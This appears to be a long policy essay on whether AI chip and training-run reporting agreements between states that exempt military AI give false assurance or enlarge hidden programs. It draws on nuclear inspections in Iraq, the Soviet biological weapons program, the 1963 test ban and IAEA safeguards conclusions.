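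According to Alexander, the US Department of Defense produced its own greenhouse gas inventory in 2024. The government was therefore able to count its military emissions, so a shortage of trained staff doesn't explain why it filed nothing the next year.

The climate record counts against the habit argument, because fuel use is much less sensitive than the size or purpose of a military AI program. If armies withhold their fuel use, they will probably withhold details of their AI programs. However, climate reporting lacked reciprocity, one of the mechanisms that might help with AI. China gains little security from knowing how much carbon dioxide the American air force emits, so it has little reason to offer its own figures in return. B would gain a lot from knowing how many chips A's army has, and might disclose its own number in exchange.

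### Whether disclosure causes trust

In these cases, routine alone never extended reporting to a sensitive activity that the rules had left out. The torture convention required states to report on the sensitive subject from the start, and experts kept asking about it. Argentina and Brazil opened their closed plants because their governments wanted to end the rivalry. In climate reporting, states had neither a duty to report on the military nor a strong political reason to do so, and the gap remained.

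The case of Argentina and Brazil also suggests that some trust has to come first. Their 1980 agreement followed the river settlement, and the presidential visits followed the return of civilian rule. Dunlap traces cautious technical cooperation back to 1974, when the river dispute was still open. But the military governments were speeding up both nuclear programs at the time, so the early contacts evidently weren't enough to end the competition.

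Once relations had improved, disclosure helped to sustain them. Brazil's success with enrichment could have alarmed Argentina, but Sarney's letter turned the news into a sign of good faith. Engineers had also spent years on the technical details, which saved time later. Menem and Collor announced the common accounting system in November 1990 and had an agreement with the IAEA thirteen months later.

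This fits Baker's version of the argument better than the idea that states get used to disclosure. Suppose there is a 30% chance that relations between A and B improve enough for a military agreement. If A and B could complete one in time in 50% of those cases without earlier practice, and in 80% with it, reporting would raise *q* from 15% to 24%. That would add about 6 to the value of the partial agreement, even if the reports didn't improve relations.

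### When omission becomes a habit

Leaving the same activity out of the report every year may also become a habit. A's officials would never learn whom to call at the defense ministry, and B's might stop asking about it. After fifteen years, A's generals could argue that the agreement had worked well without military disclosure.

It is also easier to keep leaving something out than to keep reporting it. To continue its civilian reports, A has to collect new figures and accept some exposure every year, but it can keep omitting its army by doing nothing. Even an established series of reports can end, as China's plutonium reports did after almost twenty years. Military emissions fit this pattern, since most governments changed their reporting little when the Paris Agreement removed the formal exemption. But they may have stayed silent because they wanted secrecy all along, in which case the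 years under the exemption made little difference.

The human rights committees are a counterexample. They had reviewed countries' reports since 1970 without publishing conclusions on each one, and throughout the 1980s a group of members coordinated by the Soviet Union stopped them from passing judgment on individual countries. The committees began to publish conclusions on each country, with recommendations for reform, in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended.

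## When incomplete reports create false assurance

False assurance is confidence in a state's restraint that exceeds what its reports support. Fifteen years of accurate declarations from A could give B good reason to believe that A's companies keep to the agreement, but people in B might extend that trust to A's army, which the declarations never covered. This can happen without A lying or leaving out anything the agreement requires it to report.

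### How far a clean report should lower suspicion

Suppose B's analysts think there is a 30% chance that A's army is secretly training a very large model. A then files a civilian report with nothing suspicious in it. A state without such a program would always file a clean report. A state with one would do so 95% of the time, because the exemption keeps the program out of the report. In the other 5%, the program would leave some trace, such as chips missing from a commercial data center.

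Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, gives the belief B should now hold. Imagine 1,000 states in A's position. By B's estimate 300 of them have a secret program, and 285 of those file a clean report. The other 700 all file one too. So 285 of the 985 clean reports, or about 29%, come from states with a program. In symbols:

P(program | clean report) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.29

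The report should therefore lower B's suspicion by only about one percentage point.

Suppose a minister in B mistakes the report for the result of an inspection that catches 80% of secret programs. The minister will think that only 60 of the 300 guilty states would have produced a clean result, and so will put the chance that A has a secret program at 60 out of 760, or about 8%. The gap between 29% and 8% is the false assurance. The minister's arithmetic is correct, but the minister overestimates how likely A's report was to reveal a secret program.

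The gap does harm only if it changes what B does. Suppose B would lose 10 by preparing for the secret program and 100 by facing it unprepared. At 29%, B should prepare, because doing nothing has an expected loss of 29. The minister puts that loss at 8 and does nothing. Since the real chance is still 29%, B loses 19 more on average than if it had prepared. If the reports are worth less than that to B in other ways, B would do better without them. The false assurance would make no difference if the loss from preparing were only 5, because the minister would prepare anyway, or if it were 40, because B shouldn't prepare even at 29%.

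Repeated reports can also mislead. Whatever kept the program out of the first yearly report will probably keep it out of the next nine, so the later reports add almost no evidence. If B treated all ten as independent evidence, its suspicion would fall too far, to about 20%.

### What silence shows

B might try to learn something from A's report not mentioning the army. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained in separate 1981 papers why a seller's silence can look bad when the seller knows more than customers about the quality of the goods. If the seller could easily prove that the goods were excellent and doesn't, customers should assume that they aren't.

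The same reasoning can apply to states. Suppose five states have 0, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 military chips. All of them want to look harmless, and each can publish its number with proof. If none of them published, outsiders would assume that each had the average, 20,000. The states with 0 and 10,000 would do better to publish. The average for the remaining three would then be 30,000, so the state with 20,000 would publish too. That would raise the average for the last two to 35,000, and the state with 30,000 would publish. Only the state with 40,000 would have no reason to publish, and outsiders could infer its number from its silence.

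Self-reporting works only if outsiders can check the numbers and states lose little by revealing them. Military AI meets neither condition. A state can't count the chips inside a rival's air base, and the rival's generals would want to keep the number secret.

A recognized exemption further weakens the inference from silence, because it gives every state an ordinary reason to say nothing. Suppose that without an exemption, 20% of innocent states and 90% of guilty ones would stay silent about military training. Silence would raise B's suspicion from 30% to about 66%. If 95% of both groups stay silent under the exemption, B's suspicion should stay at 30%. Under the plutonium guidelines, China had agreed to publish its civil holdings, so people noticed when it stopped. Leaving out the plutonium in weapons revealed nothing about any state, because none had agreed to publish it.

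The 30% is the right belief for someone who has learned nothing, so it isn't false assurance. False assurance begins when a reader treats a blank entry in a report as zero. China encouraged that mistake when it marked military fuel as "not occurring" in its climate inventory.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's nuclear declarations are the obvious historical test. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and had to declare all its nuclear material. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited the facilities it had declared at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad: two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, notes that these took up little more than a quarter of the site and clearly accounted for only part of the work there. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but the inspectors had no hard information about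 it.

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared material again that November. Douglas Hogg, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament on 4 December that the inspectors had concluded that all material under safeguards could be accounted for (Hansard, *HC Deb 04 December 1990 vol 182 c62W*, 1990). A week later, another MP asked whether the government would seek a report on how reliable the inspection was. Hogg refused, adding that "we have confidence in the IAEA's safeguards inspection procedures" (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 December 1990 vol 182 c339W*, 1990).

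After Iraq lost the war over Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything it had that could help make nuclear weapons. Iraq's declaration of 18 April 1991 denied having any weapons-usable material, but nine days later Iraq admitted to having some. Thorne, who led one of the inspection teams, describes what followed. In May, inspectors found stripped buildings at Tuwaitha and debris scattered to hide traces of earlier work. Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, had a far larger electricity supply than such a factory would need. On the next mission, inspectors chased a convoy leaving a military camp and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with uranium enrichment equipment.

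In July 1991 Iraq gave in and declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. In September inspectors seized a progress report on the design of a bomb. The scale of the program surprised the American armed forces too. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), their target list contained two nuclear sites on the eve of the bombing that January, and inspectors later uncovered more than twenty.

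### Who believed the inspections

Iraq's clean inspections clearly failed to reveal the program. For the objection to hold, someone must also have trusted Iraq more because of them.

The inspectors knew they were seeing only a fraction of Tuwaitha, so they had little reason to think they had cleared the whole country. They could have pressed harder for access to the rest, but not doing so would be a failure of effort or authority and wouldn't show that anyone misread a report.

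British intelligence analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, but apparently mainly because they had poor intelligence on undeclared sites, about which the inspection provided no information. In December 1990 they saw no reason to think the inspection flawed, but they concluded from it only that Iraq had not diverted its safeguarded reactor fuel by 22 November. They also thought Iraq was at least three years from producing its own material for a bomb, because they assumed it was using only centrifuges. In fact it had made most progress with a different method, which uses giant magnets. After the war they judged that Iraq could have had a bomb by 1993, at least two years earlier than they had expected.

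The conclusion about the fuel may even have been useful. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had begun a crash program in August 1990 to build a bomb from safeguarded material. It claimed it dropped the plan because the IAEA would have noticed. British analysts thought there was too little material for a bomb in any case, so Iraq's explanation may not be true. But it at least suggests that checks on declared material can matter to a government that is cheating elsewhere.

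Hogg's second answer is better evidence for the objection. A member of Parliament had asked about the reliability of the inspection, and Hogg used confidence in the IAEA's procedures as a reason not to look into it. That is roughly how false assurance would work in B. But the evidence is thin, because Hogg may have had reasons he didn't give, and his government was about to go to war with Iraq, so it was still wary of the country.

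### From too much trust to too little

The discovery embarrassed nearly everyone monitoring Iraq. The IAEA later acknowledged that the discovery raised sharp questions about national agencies as well as safeguards. In reforms meant to deal with undeclared activities, inspectors began to use environmental samples and satellite images, and in 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the model for the Additional Protocol, the agreement under which South Korea made its disclosures in 2004.

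Some governments later made the opposite mistake. Before the war, British analysts had estimated Iraq's stockpile of chemical agent at 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes by assuming that its factories had run at full capacity for two years. Iraq later declared that it had made 3,859 tonnes over the whole program and had used much of it against Iran. Inspectors couldn't fully verify that figure, but anyone who forgot that the British estimate was a worst case could take the difference as evidence of a hidden stockpile.

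The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war* describes how officials underestimated Iraq before 1991 and overestimated it in 2003. By then UN inspectors had carried out around 700 inspections at 500 sites and found no weapons of mass destruction. This is another way false assurance does harm. If B discovers that it trusted A's reports too much, it may refuse to believe a thorough inspection later, even one that should lower its suspicion from 30% to 8%.

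### The Soviet biological program

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. The Soviet Union and the United States negotiated its final wording and, according to Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, removed a ban on research and a system of on-site verification from a British draft. At the end of 1971, just before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own weapons program.

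In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly reports to build confidence in one another. The reports began in 1987 and covered topics such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. For the first few years, the Soviet Union took part while continuing its biological weapons program.

Much of that program was in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. Even its managers often lacked clearance to know about top-level decisions on biological weapons. An AI declaration could go wrong in the same way. An official in A's commerce ministry might report a company's model in good faith without knowing that the army had ordered it. Questioning that official would make B more confident in the declaration without making it more accurate.

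The exchanges don't seem to have reassured Western intelligence. In the mid-1980s, before they began, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet effort was too large for any reasonable peaceful or protective purpose. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and in May 1990 the American and British governments formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention. Biopreparat helped draft the Soviet denial. According to Ken Alibek, the official who delivered it to the foreign ministry, a deputy minister there said he knew none of it was true. Soviet officials also offered to let American specialists work at the facilities named in the complaint.

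Outside experts may have been more trusting. A paper in the UNIDIR Newsletter (1991), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, credited the two superpowers with leading, constructive roles in the 1986 agreements and expected the same of them at the next conference. But the praise was for Soviet diplomacy, not Soviet laboratories, and the paper discussed allegations of violations first.

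Wasil and colleagues see the Soviet biological weapons program as a sign that the Biological Weapons Convention relies too much on self-reporting. They are right that the convention failed to detect the program, which defectors exposed, and that failure is a good argument for adding inspections. It is weaker evidence that the reports did harm, because governments with intelligence on the program didn't believe them. The reports also can't explain the largest US step toward biological disarmament, because President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, eighteen years before countries first exchanged reports.

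Iraq and the Soviet Union also differ from A because both had promised to have no secret weapons program of the kind in question, so a reader who trusted their reports could at least point to a treaty. A and B have written the military exemption into their agreement, so B's negotiators could hardly overlook it, and B's intelligence agencies would be watching A's army anyway. The people most likely to be misled are those who hear only that A has passed its yearly review, such as voters, journalists and members of parliament who vote on the defense budget.

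### Two levels of conclusion at the IAEA

The usual reply to the objection is that the people who check a report should say exactly what their conclusion covers. The IAEA now does this every year, with different wording for different kinds of evidence. These were its conclusions for 2024, in slightly shortened form, for the 190 states where it applied safeguards, according to the IAEA:

| Conclusion | Number of states |
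|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 92 |
| Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
| Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows | 5 |
| No conclusion | 15 |

The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) distinguishes between concluding that a state's "declared" nuclear material remained in peaceful use and concluding that "all" of its nuclear material did. For the narrower conclusion, which covers only whether the state's declaration is correct, inspectors must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material or misused declared facilities. For the broader one, which also covers whether the declaration is complete, they must also find no sign of undeclared material or activities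 anywhere in the country. The IAEA considers the broader conclusion only if the state has an Additional Protocol, and only after comparing the state's reports with inspection results and outside information. The IAEA states that without a protocol, it can't give credible assurance that the declaration is complete.

Part of the outside information comes from a database that gathers news, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day for analysts to review. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any state's permission, though its coverage would be incomplete. Such a database might help B judge whether A's declaration is complete, but it would hardly be enough to support a conclusion about all of A's AI.

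For 2023 the IAEA drew only the narrower conclusion for Syria, that its declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. In the same document, the agency repeated its assessment that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour in 2007 was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the first would have a badly mistaken picture of Syria's record.

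The IAEA also withholds conclusions it can't support, even when it has no suspicions. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that Ukraine again did not receive the broader conclusion for 2025, because conditions outside its control prevented inspectors from verifying some of its material. The inspectors had found nothing in Ukraine to suggest a weapons program.

The IAEA wasn't always so strict. Under an old form of agreement for states with little or no nuclear material, a state didn't have to file an initial inventory and the IAEA couldn't carry out inspections. The Board recognized this weakness in 2005, yet for almost two decades afterward the IAEA kept issuing the narrower conclusion for many of these states with very little evidence to support it. It stopped after the conclusions for 2023, which is why 15 states in the table have no conclusion.

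The closest parallel to A and B is the five states with the most limited wording: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows them to have nuclear weapons, and in 2023 inspectors applied safeguards at only ten facilities across all five. Nobody concludes from this that the five have no bombs, because everyone knows they do. If A openly acknowledged its military AI program, B's public would be similarly unlikely to think it didn't exist, though they could still underestimate its size.

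### A survey that left out defense

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They surveyed AI rules in nineteen countries and territories and the European Union, none of which has a company training the most advanced models. They looked for four kinds of rule: assessments of large-scale risk, testing of models, bans on dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting of serious incidents.

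Schwab and colleagues were unusually careful to distinguish missing rules from incomplete searches. They recorded a "confirmed absence" if they finished a search and found no rule. If they couldn't finish it, they recorded the coverage as uncertain and investigated further. They left out defense and national security because governments often don't publish their rules in these fields, and an outsider can't tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. They explain that any count of defense rules would be "systematically incomplete" and that their findings describe civilian AI only.

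That warning affects how people should use their numbers. They found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law. Someone who quoted this as a fact about military AI would make the same mistake as B's minister, but could have avoided it by reading the methodology. Leaving defense out was probably better than publishing a partial count, because readers might have treated a low number as a finding.

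B could describe A's report similarly: "The chips that A declared were at the sites it named. We visited no military sites and draw no conclusion about A's other chips." A minister who read both sentences would have no good reason to lower their estimate from 29% to 8%, or to lower it at all. The wording would prevent the harm from false assurance, but it wouldn't give B any more real assurance about A's army, so the case for the reports would still depend on their other benefits.

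Precise wording can also be lost when busy people repeat it, and some of them have reasons to shorten it. A's government would happily quote the first sentence and drop the second, especially if that gave its exempted work political cover. Hogg's answers in 1990 suggest that a qualification can disappear quickly even without that motive. On 4 December he told Parliament about "material under safeguards", which was accurate. By 11 December he was expressing confidence in the procedures without mentioning what they covered.

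## Whether an exemption legitimizes and enlarges what stays hidden

An exemption for military AI could do harm even if everyone in B read A's reports correctly, because it may change what the two states do. Critics of partial agreements often make three claims together: that the exemption makes secret military AI acceptable, that it draws work into the exempt sector, and that the agreement reduces the pressure for a fuller one. Any of these could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

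### What would count as evidence

Suppose a member of A's parliament asks why the air force won't say what its 20,000 chips are for. Before the agreement, the minister had to defend the secrecy on its merits, but now the minister can reply that even B agreed to it. If officials kept giving that answer, or if other governments dropped objections they used to make, that would suggest the exemption had made secrecy more acceptable.

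Evidence that work had moved into the exempt sector would include chips that disappeared from A's declared total without being sold or scrapped, or commercial laboratories that became part of the defense ministry. The evidence would be stronger if these changes were less common in countries outside the agreement. Growth in military AI wouldn't show that work had moved, because armies were buying more of it anyway.

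Slow progress toward a fuller agreement is weak evidence that a partial agreement reduced the pressure for one, since the talks may have been stuck already. Stronger evidence would be leaders citing the partial agreement as a reason to stop negotiating, or a campaign for full disclosure losing its supporters soon after the signing.

### How much work would have to move

A simple model shows when displacement would outweigh the benefit of reporting. Suppose A's AI development consists of 100 equal units of work, 80 civilian and 20 exempt. Each civilian unit carries a risk of 1 if nobody reports it, and each exempt unit carries a risk of 2 because fewer outsiders can check it. The total risk is 80 + 40 = 120. If reporting cuts the civilian risk by 20%, to 64, the total falls by 16, to 104.

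Suppose some companies move work into the exempt sector to avoid reporting. The risk from each unit that moves rises from 0.8 to 2, an increase of 1.2. Reporting had reduced the total risk by 16, so that reduction is gone once about 13 units have moved (16 ÷ 1.2). That is 13% of all development, or a sixth of the civilian work. If more than that moves, A's AI is more dangerous with reporting than without it.

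In general, let *c* be the civilian share of development, *r* the cut in civilian risk from reporting, *d* the share of all development that moves, and *m* the risk of exempt work relative to unreported civilian work. Reporting lowers the risk of the civilian work that remains by *r*(*c* − *d*). The work that moves becomes riskier by *d*(*m* − 1). Reporting therefore helps only if

*r*(*c* − *d*) > *d*(*m* − 1)

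With *c* = 0.8, *r* = 0.2 and *m* = 2, it does harm once *d* passes about 13%. This limit is very sensitive to *m*. It falls to 5% if exempt work is four times as risky as civilian work, and rises to 40% if exempt work is only 1.2 times as risky. If exempt work is less risky than civilian work, moving work there lowers the total risk.

It isn't obvious that *m* is above 1 for military AI. A secret military model has fewer outside testers, and the army may connect it to weapons. But it may also run on a closed network with a few thousand users, where criminals can't ask it to write malicious software. *m* probably varies with the kind of harm.

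The share of development that moves depends on how much companies lose by reporting. A company loses little by reporting its chips, but under a narrow exemption it could avoid reporting only by putting the work under the state's direct authority, and it might then lose control of its product and many of its customers. A loose exemption would let it simply relabel the work. If stricter civilian rules raised *r* from 0.2 to 0.5, 27% of A's development could move before reporting did harm, but A's companies would have more reason to move it.

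### Where nuclear tests went after 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but exempted underground explosions whose fallout stayed inside the testing country. The comparison with AI reporting is imperfect because the treaty banned the activities it covered, and a ban gives states a much stronger reason to use an exemption than a duty to report does. Seismographs could also detect many underground tests, so the exempt activity was easier to observe than training on a military cluster would be.

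The three signatories carried out 593 tests up to the end of 1963 and 1,199 afterward, the later ones all underground, according to the yearly figures in Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute). The later period was longer, so it is fairer to compare the four years before 1963 with the four years after.

| Tests by the three signatories | 1959–1962 | 1964–1967 |
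|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere or under water | 175 | 0 |
| Underground | 71 | 234 |
| Total | 246 | 234 |

The earlier period is unusual because it includes both a moratorium that lasted until September 1961 and a rush of tests when it collapsed. The treaty looks much more restrictive when compared with the rush alone, since the three states carried out all 246 of those tests in 1961 and 1962. But over the full four years the total barely changed, and on these figures the main change was in where they tested. Kennedy (1963), in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, had predicted that the treaty would "radically limit the testing in which both nations would otherwise engage".

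The total combines a fall in Soviet tests, from 138 to 58, with a rise in American tests, from 106 to 173. The United States had more experience of testing underground, as Kennedy pointed out to the Senate, so it could use the exemption more easily. It had also started moving its tests underground before the treaty. All ten of its tests in 1961 and 57 of its 96 in 1962 were underground, so some of the later growth would probably have happened anyway.

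Even so, the treaty moved some testing underground. The Soviet Union carried out two underground tests before it signed and 494 afterward. In late 1963 the United States added Pahute Mesa, a highland area, to its Nevada test site because it needed somewhere to set off larger bombs underground.

Moving nuclear tests underground was good for public health. According to the United Nations, a fully contained underground test emits negligible fallout compared with an atmospheric one, although tests that vent to the surface can release a lot of radioactive debris. So *m* was far below 1 for fallout, and most of the benefit came from moving the tests. It was closer to 1 for weapons development. Kennedy told the Senate that other powers could develop weapons more cheaply and quickly by testing in the atmosphere, but underground tests worked well enough that both superpowers kept testing for decades.

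### Benefits above ground and approval below

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a National Security Archive document collection, calls the treaty a significant public health success. It cites a 2001 study by American health agencies, which tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out 117 atmospheric tests in 1962 alone. None of the three signatories carried out another after 1963, but France and China stayed outside the treaty and carried out 69 more by 1980.

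Burr and Montford also conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop nuclear arms, because it made underground tests routine. The treaty's wording did not endorse these tests. In the preamble to the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), the three governments said they sought to end all nuclear tests "for all time" and would continue negotiating to that end. In the copy kept by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1964), Article I adds that its provision on underground explosions is "without prejudice" to a later treaty banning all tests.

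Washington gave the approval to help get the treaty ratified. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, could have blocked the treaty in the Senate, and they supported it only on conditions that included continued testing. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, promised that underground testing, "which is permitted under the treaty", would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward" with the money and staff it needed, and that the government would maintain strong weapons laboratories. In the Senate debate recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a senator defending the treaty said the government intended to keep its superiority through intensive underground testing.

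This is better evidence for the charge about approval than anything in the treaty itself. The negotiators had left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how to check them, and within weeks the president was guaranteeing a program of such tests. The Joint Chiefs had already wanted to test in every environment, and the treaty gave them an occasion to get their promise in writing. A's generals might similarly accept civilian reports only if the government guaranteed the army's AI budget for ten years. The agreement would then have enlarged the exempt program even if no company moved its work.

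### The long wait for a full ban

In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Multilateral talks on a comprehensive ban began in 1994, and the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, 33 years after the limited test ban. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* notes that it still isn't in force, because nine states whose ratification it requires haven't ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

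The limited treaty may have contributed to the delay. Fear of fallout had driven much of the movement against testing, and Burr and Montford write that the treaty eased that fear around the world. People who had worried about radioactive material in their food had less reason to protest underground tests in Nevada.

A fuller agreement had also come fairly close. In the spring of 1960 the negotiators agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests, with a moratorium on those. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of a deal at that month's Paris summit disappeared. A critic could reasonably say that governments gave up on the fuller agreement too early.

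But the setback came three years before the limited treaty, so the treaty can't have caused it. Further talks also failed in early 1963 over the number of inspections. The United States had proposed banning only the other kinds of test in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected this too until the late spring of 1963. The end of the Cold War is probably what finally stopped the superpowers' tests. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the comprehensive talks began.

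### The critics' best case

The charges are most convincing together. A government wins its armed forces' consent with promises about the exempt program. The program then grows, which gives more people a reason to oppose a full agreement, while the public thinks someone has dealt with the problem.

Spring (1999) gives an older example in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and other very large warships, but its signatories kept building cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which it didn't limit. By 1930, according to Spring, the United States had lost its overall naval parity with Britain and its superiority over Japan, and few Americans seemed concerned.

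Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, judge the same treaty more favorably because the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade, even as other arming continued. Neither account shows whether the navies built more cruisers because of the treaty or would have built them anyway. If they would have built them anyway, the treaty didn't displace arming into cruisers, and the saving on battleships was a real gain.

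Critics have a current example in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary safety agreement that six American technology companies signed in September 2026. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, warns that it risks being "little more than a convenient cover" for its signatories. The warning is about money. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus showed an operating loss of $8 billion for 2025, and Mahmood suspects that laboratories want to cut loss-making investment and present the cuts as caution. Mahmood also objects that the accord leaves out autonomous weapons and is not binding, but doesn't accuse the signatories of using it to hide military work.

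The accord is more relevant to the charge about pressure. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as having achieved the goal, although the one-page text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stricter rules. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) covers the president's refusal and the accord in the same story. The timing alone isn't evidence for the critics' charge, but they would have evidence if the administration began to cite the accord as a reason not to negotiate with China.

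### Programs that came before any deal

Defenders of partial agreements can reply that states run secret programs with or without an exemption. The United States was testing underground before the treaty exempted underground tests, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program in breach of a convention that had no exemption for one. Armed forces are already building secret AI systems, with no reporting agreement to exempt them. If A and B ended their agreement, A would still run the cluster at its air base.

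This reply answers the idea that an exemption creates secret programs, but it doesn't show that an exemption leaves their size unchanged. Pahute Mesa and Kennedy's promises both came after the deal. The reply works best against a critic who prefers no agreement to a partial one, because without an agreement A's army would be just as secret and A's companies would also report nothing to B.

### Why fuller deals are rare

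The other reply is that a fuller agreement may not be available. Coe and Vaynman offer a theory of why, modeling one state that can arm in secret and another that wants to stop it. For a deal to be possible, the chance of catching a violation must be high enough to deter cheating. But the checks must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned to attack or arm than keep to the deal. If checks revealed only whether the other state was complying, the two could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the checks as strong as necessary.

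Suppose state B would accept an agreement limiting state A's AI only if B had at least a 60% chance each year of catching a forbidden training run. B's inspectors would have to walk around A's military bases to have that chance there. If A thinks that any checks giving B more than a 40% chance would expose its air defenses, no level of checking at the bases is acceptable to both states. Commercial data centers hold fewer military secrets, so A might tolerate checks there that gave B a 90% chance, and both states could accept any level between 60% and 90%. They would end up with an agreement that covered companies and left out the military.

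The naval treaties and the test ban both fit this account. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers could count them and no inspectors were needed. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have shown other countries how low its military stocks had fallen. Kennedy told the Senate that the test ban treaty prohibited "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police". Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness.

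Iraq shows what can happen when one side insists on full access. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, but it was also trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. Inspectors needed to enter his palaces and question the office that guarded him, because that office had also hidden the weapons programs. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed these visits because he feared for his life and his government. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had banned weapons, which he did not, and the United States invaded in 2003.

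Coe and Vaynman apply the same reasoning to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They argue that criticizing the deal for this gap overlooks the possibility that Iran would have rejected any deal that closed it.

A fuller AI agreement looks at least as difficult. Mahmood writes that American policymakers want to extend their country's lead over China to as much as two years before they negotiate. In the earlier calculation, the partial agreement was assumed to be worth 30 out of 100, so holding out for a full agreement made sense only if it had at least a 30% chance of success. If displacement and promises to the generals cut the partial agreement's value to 10, a 10% chance would be enough.

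The theory also doesn't justify every exemption A might want. Coe and Vaynman explain limits on arms, which need checks strong enough to deter cheating. A and B have agreed only to report, so B could tolerate weaker checks. A has good reason to keep foreign inspectors out of its air base, but reporting a single total for the army's chips would reveal far less than an inspection.

What a state needs to hide can also change. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realized it couldn't accept such inspections on its own territory. When talks resumed in 1985, American officials devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their military was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the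 country. In 1987 the two governments signed a treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles and allowed inspectors to check compliance.

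## How an agreement can make partial reports worth more

A's army may need to hide what its models do but not how many chips it has. A and B can therefore choose how much an exemption covers, and three designs span most of the range.

Under a silent exemption, A reports its civilian chips, sites and large training runs but says nothing about its armed forces and intelligence agencies. A and B have had this kind of agreement so far.

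Under a notified exemption, A files the same civilian reports but also tells B whenever it moves chips into the exempt sector. Once a year, A gives B a single total for all its military and intelligence chips, without saying where they are or how it uses them.

Under a full listing, A declares the location and number of chips of every large cluster on its territory, no matter who owns it. Only the content of the military work stays secret. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues resembles this, since it puts military clusters on the same register as civilian ones.

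A's air base, with its 20,000 chips, is an exempted program under a silent exemption. Under a full listing, it is an acknowledged program if A lists it and a concealed one if A leaves it off.

### How the designs compare

| | Silent exemption | Notified exemption | Full listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit: visible civilian sector | Good, but sites can vanish from the list | Good | Good |
| Benefit: concealment becomes a provable breach | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
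| Benefit: baseline for intelligence agencies | Moderate | Good | Best |
| Benefit: habits of disclosure | Weak | Some | Some |
| Harm: false assurance | High risk | Lower risk | Lower risk, but about content |
| Harm: legitimizing and enlarging secret work | Work can move unseen | More formal approval, but visible growth | Little reason to move work |

All three designs require the same civilian reports, so they differ on the first benefit only in whether the civilian list stays complete. Under a silent exemption, A could give its army a data center with 57,000 chips and drop the site from the next report without explanation. Under a notified exemption, A would have to announce the move, and the chips would reappear in the military total. Under a full listing, the site would stay on the list.

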